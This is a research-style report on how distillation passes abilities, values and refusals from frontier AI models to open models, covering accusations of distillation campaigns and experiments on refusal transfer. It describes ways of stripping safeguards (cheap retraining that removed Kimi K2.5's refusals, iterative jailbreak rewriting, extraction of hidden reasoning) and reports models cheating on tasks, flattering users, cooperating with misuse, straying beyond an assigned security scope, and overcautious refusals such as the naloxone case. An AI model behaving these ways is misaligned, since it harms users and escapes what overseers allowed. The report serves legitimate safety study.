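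New models learn directly from old ones. Companies add their models' successful answers and reasoning to the next model's training data. They choose this text for its quality, but it may also carry the older model's habits. Forethought cites an experiment in which a student model became more inclined to cheat on tasks, even though researchers had removed every example of actual cheating from the teacher model's text. Models may also learn how AI systems behave from what people write about them online, though post-training removes most of this effect.

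Another reason is that companies find these documents hard to change. A substantial revision needs agreement from lawyers, engineers and managers. Companies have also seen their models' current behaviour in billions of conversations and know many of its faults, whereas a new approach could fail in unexpected ways. Forethought infers this from how large organisations generally behave and has no measurements of it.

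Users and programmers also come to depend on a model's behaviour. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o partly because users were attached to its manner. Programmers who build on a model that refuses harmful requests may not add a filter, and would need one if its successor were more permissive.

The last reason is public expectation, which may do good. If people are used to chatbots that treat politicians impartially, a company or government that wanted a biased one would face protest.

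Forethought acknowledges that developers can probably train away a specific, noticeable habit by adding examples of the opposite behaviour. General attitudes are harder to change. Developers could easily correct the naloxone refusal once they noticed it, but they might find it harder to correct a general tendency to treat medical questions as dangerous.

Forethought's argument mostly concerns successive models from one company, and it applies differently to models that other companies make by copying. A copying developer is less attached to the behaviour because it did not write the rules. It can also change teacher models, as the Allen Institute did for some of Olmo 3's data. But the old and new teachers there were all OpenAI models, so the newer answers could contain any fault that OpenAI had not noticed. Published datasets can also keep a fault in circulation after OpenAI corrects it,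 because the answers its earlier models wrote remain until someone replaces them.

There is some evidence that inherited values fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. With about 3,000 documents, the model scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-tuning. But compassion for animals is an unusual value that nothing in the later examples supported. A habit of refusing might last longer, because the answers that developers copy for other purposes also contain refusals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also say that attempts to train models away from the standard assistant character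 have either failed or made the models seriously unstable.

### Whose values become the default

A company can correct a mistake it recognises, but it may not want to change its model's views on politics, religion or acceptable risk, because it may have intended them. The objection is that people in other countries receive a few companies' views as the default, without having had any say in them. For example, a developer who copies a model to get its refusals to help with weapons might also get its attitude to divorce.

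Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, reduced this lean only slightly. The models and the American respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

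This does not prove that distillation spread American values. Haslett and colleagues mention distillation as one possible cause, but also point out that about half the text on the web is in English. Training models to be harmless may also contribute, since American respondents rated avoiding harm to others as especially important, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Survey answers are also a limited guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

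Researchers who favour pluralistic alignment want AI systems to serve people who disagree about values. A system could, for example, present several reasonable positions or let a community choose its own defaults. Training an open model to copy one frontier model's answers makes both harder, because each answer teaches it one way of handling a disputed question.

Some developers already reject values their models would otherwise inherit. The Allen Institute, for example, filtered Chinese political values out of Olmo 3's data. But developers can only remove the values they notice, and they are less likely to notice values they share. An American team would probably spot Chinese official positions more readily than its own assumptions about religion.

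The objection is weak when applied to refusing to help someone make a nerve agent, because few societies would want to allow such help. It is stronger for sex, religion and politics, and for medical questions where countries differ over how much risk patients may choose to take.

### Finding and correcting shared mistakes

The main reply to the monoculture argument is that shared mistakes are easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that investigators can trace a bad outcome to its source more easily when one algorithm makes every decision than when many different algorithms do. If ten open models refuse to explain naloxone because they all copied one teacher, a single report could alert all their developers.

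However, a single report will not correct all ten models. A company that runs its model as a service can update it for every user at once, but the developer of an open model cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. Developers would also need to know that their models share a source. Outsiders can trace a fault in Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 through the published training data, but most developers do not publish their data. Shared mistakes are therefore easier to correct only if developers disclose which teacher models they used and keep releasing new versions.

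Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a single system can combine many independent judgements. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many separate estimates chose slightly better people than firms that each relied on its own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary estimate. A developer could likewise train a model on several teachers, but this would help less if the teachers shared faults.

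Competition might also keep models different. Raghavan found that companies competing for the same customers have reason to differ from their rivals, although the market still produces less variety than is best for society. On safety, this pressure may favour models that refuse less, because customers notice a refusal more readily than a well-judged answer.

Copying a frontier model's answers can reduce the range of views in an open model, even if the company that built the frontier model chose carefully, because those answers reflect decisions by one company's staff. *Echoes of Power* (2025), a comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, notes that training text inevitably carries the political and cultural views of its sources. A developer who copied no other model would therefore still inherit the views common on the English-language web, but those views come from millions of writers who disagree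 with one another.

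## The case that abilities spread and safeguards do not

The favourable case and the monoculture objection both depend on student models taking on their teachers' behaviour. Leading American developers doubt that this happens, and accuse Chinese companies of copying their models' abilities without the safeguards. If they are right, copying does little to make small developers' models safer and spreads few mistaken refusals, but it puts dangerous abilities into models that will use them for anyone.

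Anthropic has safeguards that keep its models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, says copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that such models remain good at coding but pick up "little, if any, of the safety training" of the models they copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, argues that a copy can learn a frontier model's abilities "without inheriting the safeguards". Between February and November, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Its summary is mainly about economics and presents the copying as a threat to American technological leadership.

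The companies' claim is hard to assess because "safeguards" covers both a model's own dispositions and outside measures such as filters. Distillation never transfers the outside measures, but open models lack them whether or not their developers copied anything. Whether it transfers the dispositions is an empirical question, which the Forum's wording addresses most directly. OpenAI's post is more cautious. It describes someone who copies a model and then deploys the copy without comparable protections, and that person's choices would explain the missing safeguards whether or not distillation transfers dispositions.

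### The accusations

MiniMax made over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained of, targeting coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, made over 3.4 million, targeting similar skills as well as reasoning, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek made about 150,000, which it used to collect Claude's reasoning and have Claude grade answers against set criteria.

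Anthropic traced the fraudulent accounts through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The three agencies made a broader accusation. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Their list of targets includes:

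- for DeepSeek, reasoning, legal work, question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities";
- for Moonshot, software engineering and mathematics, with data from Claude Fable 5 going into Kimi K3;
- for Alibaba, software engineering, customer-service dialogue and the creation of images and characters;
- for StepFun, coding and tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

Some of these targets, such as customer-service dialogue and general question answering, also show how a model handles complaints, requests for advice and questions it tends to avoid. If the agencies are right, some of the Chinese companies collected examples of how their teacher models behave as well as what they can do, which weakens the idea that only abilities pass on.

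The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 may explain the discrepancy.

In September 2026, OpenAI separately accused people working for Moonshot of being behind a "core cluster" of attempts to extract the reasoning it hides from customers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July. OpenAI published no technical evidence linking the activity to Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

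### How skills could pass without refusals

Copying a cautious model can produce an incautious one because the result depends on which requests the developer sends. A frontier model rarely refuses to repair a program or solve an equation, so a developer who sends it only such requests gets very few refusals back.

Suppose a developer sends a teacher a million programming requests, 10,000 of which touch on computer security. The teacher refuses a fifth of the security requests and one in a thousand of the others, which makes about 3,000 refusals, or 0.3 per cent of the answers. The developer then runs every program the teacher wrote and keeps only the answers that work. A refusal contains no program, so this check discards all the refusals, even if the developer never thought about them. The student's training data therefore contains no examples of the teacher refusing.

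Such training gives the student no examples of how to respond to harmful requests, so its responses to them depend mostly on what it learned before and on any safety training its developer adds. The version of Olmo 3 trained on mathematics was almost as unsafe as the base model, which suggests that training a skill does little by itself to make a model refuse, although that training did not use a teacher's answers.

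Safeguards outside the model leave even less trace in the data. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column on open models, notes that a user who asks Claude Fable even a simple question about biology has to use a less powerful model instead. A developer who tried to collect Fable's answers on biology would get the weaker model's answers, which would not teach a student model when to hold back.

This mechanism depends on which prompts the developer chooses, not on whether the teacher model's owner agreed to the copying. A university that copied only mathematics, with permission, would also miss the refusals. The Allen Institute got refusals from DeepSeek R1 because it set out to collect them. A company that collected general conversation would get some without trying, unless it filtered them out. The claim that safeguards do not spread is therefore most plausible for narrow collections of code and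 mathematics, which is mostly what Anthropic described.

Even a student that picks up some refusals may become more dangerous. The chance that a harmful request produces working help is roughly

$$p = c \times s$$

where $c$ is the share of such requests that the model complies with and $s$ is the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model complies with 40 per cent of requests and succeeds at 10 per cent of the tasks it attempts, so that 4 per cent of requests produce working help. After training on a frontier model's answers, it complies with only 20 per cent but succeeds at half, and the figure rises to 10 per cent. The copy is more cautious than the model its developer would otherwise have released, as the favourable case predicts, but it is more useful to a criminal. Somebody who keeps rewording a request until the model agrees would gain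 even more, since the success rate is then all that matters.

Anthropic asserts in its post that safeguards are lost, but neither it nor the Forum published a test of whether copied models refuse less. Anthropic was in a good position to run one, because it had followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the model's release. It could have put the same harmful requests to that model and its predecessor.

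### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI did run an experiment, but it tested abilities. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, comparable to the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, and it worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same pretrained model. One trained on the teacher's final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries, all of which a customer can see. The other trained on the teacher's exact reasoning. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning.

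OpenAI tested the students' cyber ability with SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in software such as web browsers. The scores below, in per cent, come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

| Stage and length of reasoning allowed | Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
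|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

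The student that saw the exact reasoning did better on both tests with the largest computing allowance. After reinforcement learning, it did worse than the other student when the allowance was small, possibly because a student that has learned to reason at length uses up the allowance before it finishes. A Spanish account, OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, likewise reports that after reinforcement learning this student was ahead only with the maximum computing tested.

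OpenAI concluded that a student model can learn skills from records of legitimate work and apply them beyond that work, and that hiding the teacher's reasoning can limit this transfer. The results give some support to the claim about hidden reasoning. They do not show how much distillation adds to the student's abilities overall, because neither news account gives the student's score before it was trained on the teacher's work.

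The two accounts also mention no test of whether the students refused harmful requests. The students must have attempted exploits in ExploitBench, since a model that refused them all would have scored zero. But frontier models also attempt these exploits when testers ask them to, so this does not show that the students were less cautious than their teacher. OpenAI's study therefore supports the claim that abilities spread but does not test whether safeguards do.

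Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, cast doubt on the value of hiding models' reasoning. They found that, after further reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current services improved a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces would have. This makes abilities more likely to spread even if providers hide their models' reasoning.

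### Tests of released models

Independent evaluators have tested several models from the accused companies. The most informative evaluation of conduct compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Jack Clark summarised it in issue 454 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The evaluation has ties to one of the accusers, Anthropic, because Clark co-founded the company and some of the researchers belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme.

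The researchers found that Kimi K2.5 had abilities similar to those of the two American models in fields with both peaceful and harmful uses. It refused significantly fewer requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than they did. In an automated behavioural audit, it was also substantially more likely than they were to cooperate with misuse, follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and flatter users.

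These results fit the claim that safeguards do not spread, but Kimi K2.5 had substantial ones. It refused every request in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, until researchers deliberately retrained it. The retraining took an expert about ten hours and less than 500 dollars of computing. It reduced refusals to 5 per cent, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. Copied refusals would presumably be as easy to remove, so they would offer little protection against somebody with that expertise.

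Clark thought Kimi K2.5's safety problems were less severe than those of DeepSeek V3.2, although Anthropic attributes more than 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek. If copying Claude removed a model's caution, one might expect Kimi K2.5 to have the worse problems. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the exchanges may have been used to train later models. Clark instead suggests that less capable models tend to be less safe.

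The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, concentrating on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two exercises. One, ExploitBench, used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

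| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to take full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and helped with both exercises without objecting. GLM-5.2, the open model in the last column, comes from Z.AI, which the American agencies also accuse.

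The test does not show that Kimi K3 is less cautious than its alleged teacher. The institutes had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full abilities, and those models then developed more exploits than Kimi K3 did, so their own dispositions evidently did not prevent it. Much of what stops the public from using the American models for such attacks may therefore be the outside safeguards, which a student model could not have learned from their answers. For cyberattacks, losing those safeguards may matter more than losing the dispositions.

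CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on security as well as performance and cost.

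Cost has since become one of DeepSeek's strengths. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Open models from China can also match commercial American models at some security work. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications, each with 14 flaws built in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models. It cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with 9.54 dollars for the cheapest American model.

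That test included one measure of conduct, which was how often a model reported findings outside the lead it was assigned to follow up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so at least 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with under 2.5 per cent for the others. A security tester whose model strays in this way could end up attacking systems without permission. The figures come from a single vendor, which used the models inside its own software, so they may not hold elsewhere.

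None of these tests can isolate the effect of distillation, because each company starts from its own base model, trains on its own data and decides how much safety training to add. Kimi K2.5's refusals on HarmBench could have come from Claude's answers or from Moonshot's own work. Chinese law and politics also affect the models. Kimi K2.5 refused more questions on sensitive Chinese politics than the American models did, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused even more, so these refusals probably reflect decisions made in China. Claude may still have contributed to them, since Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used it to write replies that avoid censored topics.

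To find out what distillation does, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with a frontier model's answers and the other with answers from elsewhere, and then test both on the same harmful requests. Comparing Kimi with Claude shows only that the two models differ, and they would differ even if Moonshot had never used Claude. Researchers have run controlled experiments on refusals, but with models smaller than Kimi and Claude.

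### How much copying explains

The accusers also assume that distillation accounts for much of the Chinese models' ability. Nathan Lambert, who led Tülu 3, doubts this. In his response to Anthropic on Interconnects, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model and guessed that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing.

He took the other two companies more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be a reasonable amount to use. Data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training if the companies worked out how to use it.

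Lambert's main reason for doubt is that the strongest models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate and learn from its own attempts. This takes most of the computing, and another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. He concluded that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies achieve in post-training. That is hard to reconcile with the American agencies' later view that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

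OpenAI's figures partly support him. On SEC-bench Pro, the student that trained on summaries went from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent after reinforcement learning, a much larger change than the gap between the two students at either stage. But work by Javaheri and colleagues suggests that the two methods strengthen each other, since reinforcement learning lets a developer get more out of imperfect copies. A company that lacks processors might value a teacher's answers for the same reason. Lambert describes paying for another company's model as a way to get more computing without buying a large cluster.

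If Lambert is right, the abilities would have spread to open models anyway, perhaps a little later, so blocking distillation would not keep them out. It might even remove a source of refusals if the companies put nothing in its place. If the agencies are right, blocking distillation could delay dangerous open models considerably, and any refusals lost with it would matter less. Settling the question would require one of the Chinese companies to train a large model with and without the American data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

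Some of the evidence about particular models is also disputed. The White House claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable, and the three agencies repeated the claim in September, but Semafor reports that some AI experts doubt it.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make these accusations, also have something to gain, because they sell access to their models in competition with open models that cost less or nothing. Anthropic's post presents distillation as a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI supports tighter chip controls and a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign copiers. The warning about lost safeguards makes these measures look like protection for the public as well as for the companies. The companies' interests are a reason to want measurements from somebody else, though they do not make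 the warning false, and Anthropic explained in fair detail how it traced the accounts.

Terms that OpenAI introduced on 20 November 2026 may make it harder to copy its models' safety behaviour as well as their abilities. The terms forbid anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models to write, grade or select training data. The ban also covers people who do this on behalf of others. A small developer who wanted only the refusals would therefore break the same rule as a company that wanted the coding ability, if the developer's model counted as a substitute.

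## Whether refusals transfer

A ban on copying refusals disadvantages small developers only if refusals can be copied. Researchers have tested this by training small open models on larger models' answers and comparing the attack success rate before and after. This rate is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, so lower is safer.

In some experiments, the teacher's answers concern harmless tasks, and any change in the student's refusals is a side effect. In others, researchers deliberately collect the teacher's refusals. Most of the teachers were open models, although one study used o1-mini, a small proprietary model that OpenAI released in 2024. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about students of current frontier models.

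### Harmless training data

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three open models into smaller ones from the same families: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. The students had already been trained as assistants and already refused most harmful requests. The training data were the 15,000 ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset. Training gave equal weight to the dataset's reference answers and the teacher's output probabilities.

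The team also trained two versions of each student, one on plain text and one with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. For comparison, it trained other students on the reference answers without a teacher. It tested every student with the chat template, because people normally use these models that way. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

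| Student | Test | Before | Reference answers only, chat template | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
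| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on every test, including two that the table leaves out. Distillation with plain text did much less damage, except to Llama on HarmBench, but it improved the students' answers to ordinary instructions only a sixth to a half as much as distillation with the template did.

Some of the damage occurs even without distillation. Qwen became about equally unsafe with or without a teacher, and so did Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Training an assistant to answer thousands of harmless requests seems to weaken its habit of refusing, no matter who wrote the answers. But on HarmBench, a teacher made the loss of safety clearly larger for two of the students. Llama reached 39.8 per cent with a teacher and 22.5 per cent without one, and Gemma reached 19.6 per cent with and 13.3 per cent without.

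Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format matters most, but their own figures suggest that it also matters whether the teacher's and student's formats match. When only the Llama student saw the template, its HarmBench rate was 13.4 per cent, and when only the teacher saw it, the rate was 11.4. Both are close to the original 12.2 and well below the 29.8 that resulted when neither model saw the template, so the student's format alone cannot explain the results.

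The team also looked for the change inside the models. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$. The average difference between these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction":

$$r_{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_{\ell}^{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\ell}^{\text{safe}}]}{\lVert\mathbb{E}[h_{\ell}^{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\ell}^{\text{safe}}]\rVert_{2}}$$

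The denominator scales the result to length one, so researchers can compare directions from two models. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction has not moved. After plain-text distillation, the similarity between the student's direction and its original one was 0.97 to 0.99. After distillation with the template, it was 0.75 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma. In Gemma, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also shrank by about half. The students therefore distinguished the two kinds of request less well, which is a deeper change than a change in phrasing.

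The experiment has limits. The team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and had other models judge the answers. It did not test code or mathematics, which make up most of what Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of collecting.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found a similar loss in medical models. They trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 answers that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, gave to questions from medical datasets. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the original Llama, Meditron and the trained Llama. A safety classifier labelled 46 per cent of the original Llama's answers unsafe, compared with 66 per cent of Meditron's and 86 per cent of the trained Llama's. On 5,000 machine-written requests, the figures were 47.7, 48.9 and 65.3 per cent respectively.

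This evidence is weaker than it looks. The student gave a substantive answer to 78 per cent of the 50 requests before training, so training had little room to make it less cautious. The teacher's scores are hard to reconcile, because it gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the requests, yet the classifier called 66 per cent of its replies unsafe. The student also copied its teacher poorly, since its answers to harmless medical questions were slightly less similar to Meditron's than the original Llama's answers were. The study therefore shows that training on harmless answers can make a model less safe, but not that the student had otherwise become a good copy.

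### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models along with R1, each a Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's output. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares these with the ordinary assistants that Alibaba and Meta built from the same families. The researchers work for the telecommunications company China Unicom and used a Chinese-language test. One part has multiple-choice questions about risky content, and the other has questions a model should decline. Each cell gives the ordinary assistant's score and then the distilled model's, in per cent.

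| Model | Recognises risky content | Declines risky questions | Gives harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

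Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally reduced safety. Four of the six models became worse at recognising risky content, and all six became worse at recognising discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers, so the result depends on whether safety means recognising risky content or not producing it.

The comparison is also flawed because five of the distilled models did not start out as assistants. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists the models DeepSeek started from, and only Llama 3.3 70B is an assistant version. For the other five, the table compares DeepSeek's post-training with Alibaba's or Meta's, so it cannot show that a model lost refusals it once had. Only the 70B model allows a true before-and-after comparison. After distillation, it recognised risky content less often, but it declined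 slightly more questions and gave half as many harmful answers.

R1 was also a poor source of refusals. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts. Additional training repaired much of the damage. The China Unicom team trained R1 and the six distilled models on about 50,000 examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning exercises. Recognition of risky content rose by 10.7 percentage points overall and refusals of risky questions rose by 18.4 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

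### Copying refusals on purpose

If training on a cautious model's harmless answers does not transfer its refusals, a developer could train on the refusals directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* and found that it made the trained models less safe.

One study trained three open assistants on o1-mini's replies to 28,190 prompts, in ten languages, designed to draw out harmful answers. It then tested them on 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as judge. O1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of the test prompts. All three assistants gave unsafe answers more often after the training, although the increase for Llama was not statistically significant. Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, and repeated runs gave similar results.

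| Student | Measure | Before | Trained on all o1-mini replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsafe answers (%) | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | School mathematics (%) | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unsafe answers (%) | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | School mathematics (%) | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unsafe answers (%) | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
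| Qwen3 8B | School mathematics (%) | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Larger models from the same families also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so the small size of the first three does not explain the failure. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a few added ones made little difference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer three explanations, which may work together. The one they could test concerns the replies themselves. Another model classed 57 per cent of them as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, which are careful and partly helpful but stay just on the safe side, such as a historical account of a sensitive subject or a way of steering a violent role-play. A small student model may learn from the boundary answers to engage with dangerous requests, without learning where o1-mini stops.

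They also suggest that distillation amplifies a teacher's few mistakes, and that narrow training makes a model forget what it knew. They consider forgetting the most important cause. The drop in mathematics performance supports this, since refusals have nothing to do with arithmetic. The drop was also about the same whichever replies the students trained on.

When the boundary answers were removed, leaving only simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as before. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than forgetting for Llama and Qwen. However, the smaller dataset also meant less training, which may explain some of the improvement. Apart from the mathematics, all the test prompts were harmful, so the figures do not show whether the students had simply learned to refuse anything that sounded sensitive.

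### Copying the reasoning as well

OpenAI does not show customers o1-mini's full reasoning, so the students in that study saw which requests the teacher refused but not why. Deliberative alignment teaches the reasons too. The teacher receives a request and a written safety policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A filter removes unsafe results, and the student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not on the policy text. The student should then be able to respond correctly without being shown the policy.

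Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with seven open teachers: Alibaba's QwQ-32B and six distilled models from DeepSeek. The students were assistants with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The training prompts came from STAR-41K, a public collection covering subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm. The policies specified when the teacher should refuse outright and when it should give a toned-down or purely educational answer.

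The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on harmful requests from WildJailbreak for three of the teachers.

| Student | Before | Taught by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Taught by R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Taught by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
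| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 20.4 |

Across all seven teachers, the rate fell in 22 of the 35 pairings for which the study gives a starting figure. On Do-Anything-Now prompts, it fell in 27. Deliberately copying refusals can therefore work, even with teachers that are not especially safe without a policy. Larger teachers were not reliably better. Llama 3.2 1B became much safer with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but much less safe with a 70-billion-parameter one.

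The students also resisted repeated attacks better. In one test, another model rewrote each harmful request for up to eight rounds, using the target's replies to improve it. The attack succeeded on 68 per cent of requests against the original Qwen2.5 7B and 18 per cent after training. Against Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 88 to 68 per cent, so the trained model was still easy to break.

The copied caution was unstable. When a student gave an unsafe answer, more than half of eight attempts at the same request were often safe. Its unsafe answers were also closer to what the original model would have written, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. Training seems to have added the new behaviour without removing the old one. Pathmanathan and Huang used this by having the student write eight answers and keeping the one whose internal state was least like the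 original model's. Attack success fell by a further 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the test, but general ability fell too, and each question needed eight answers instead of one.

### What decides the outcome

Training on data without refusals can't teach a student when to refuse, and it tends to weaken whatever refusals the student already has. However, *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a teacher's correct answers to ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions can shift how a student weighs human welfare against getting a job done. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) also describes documented cases of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that show no sign of it.

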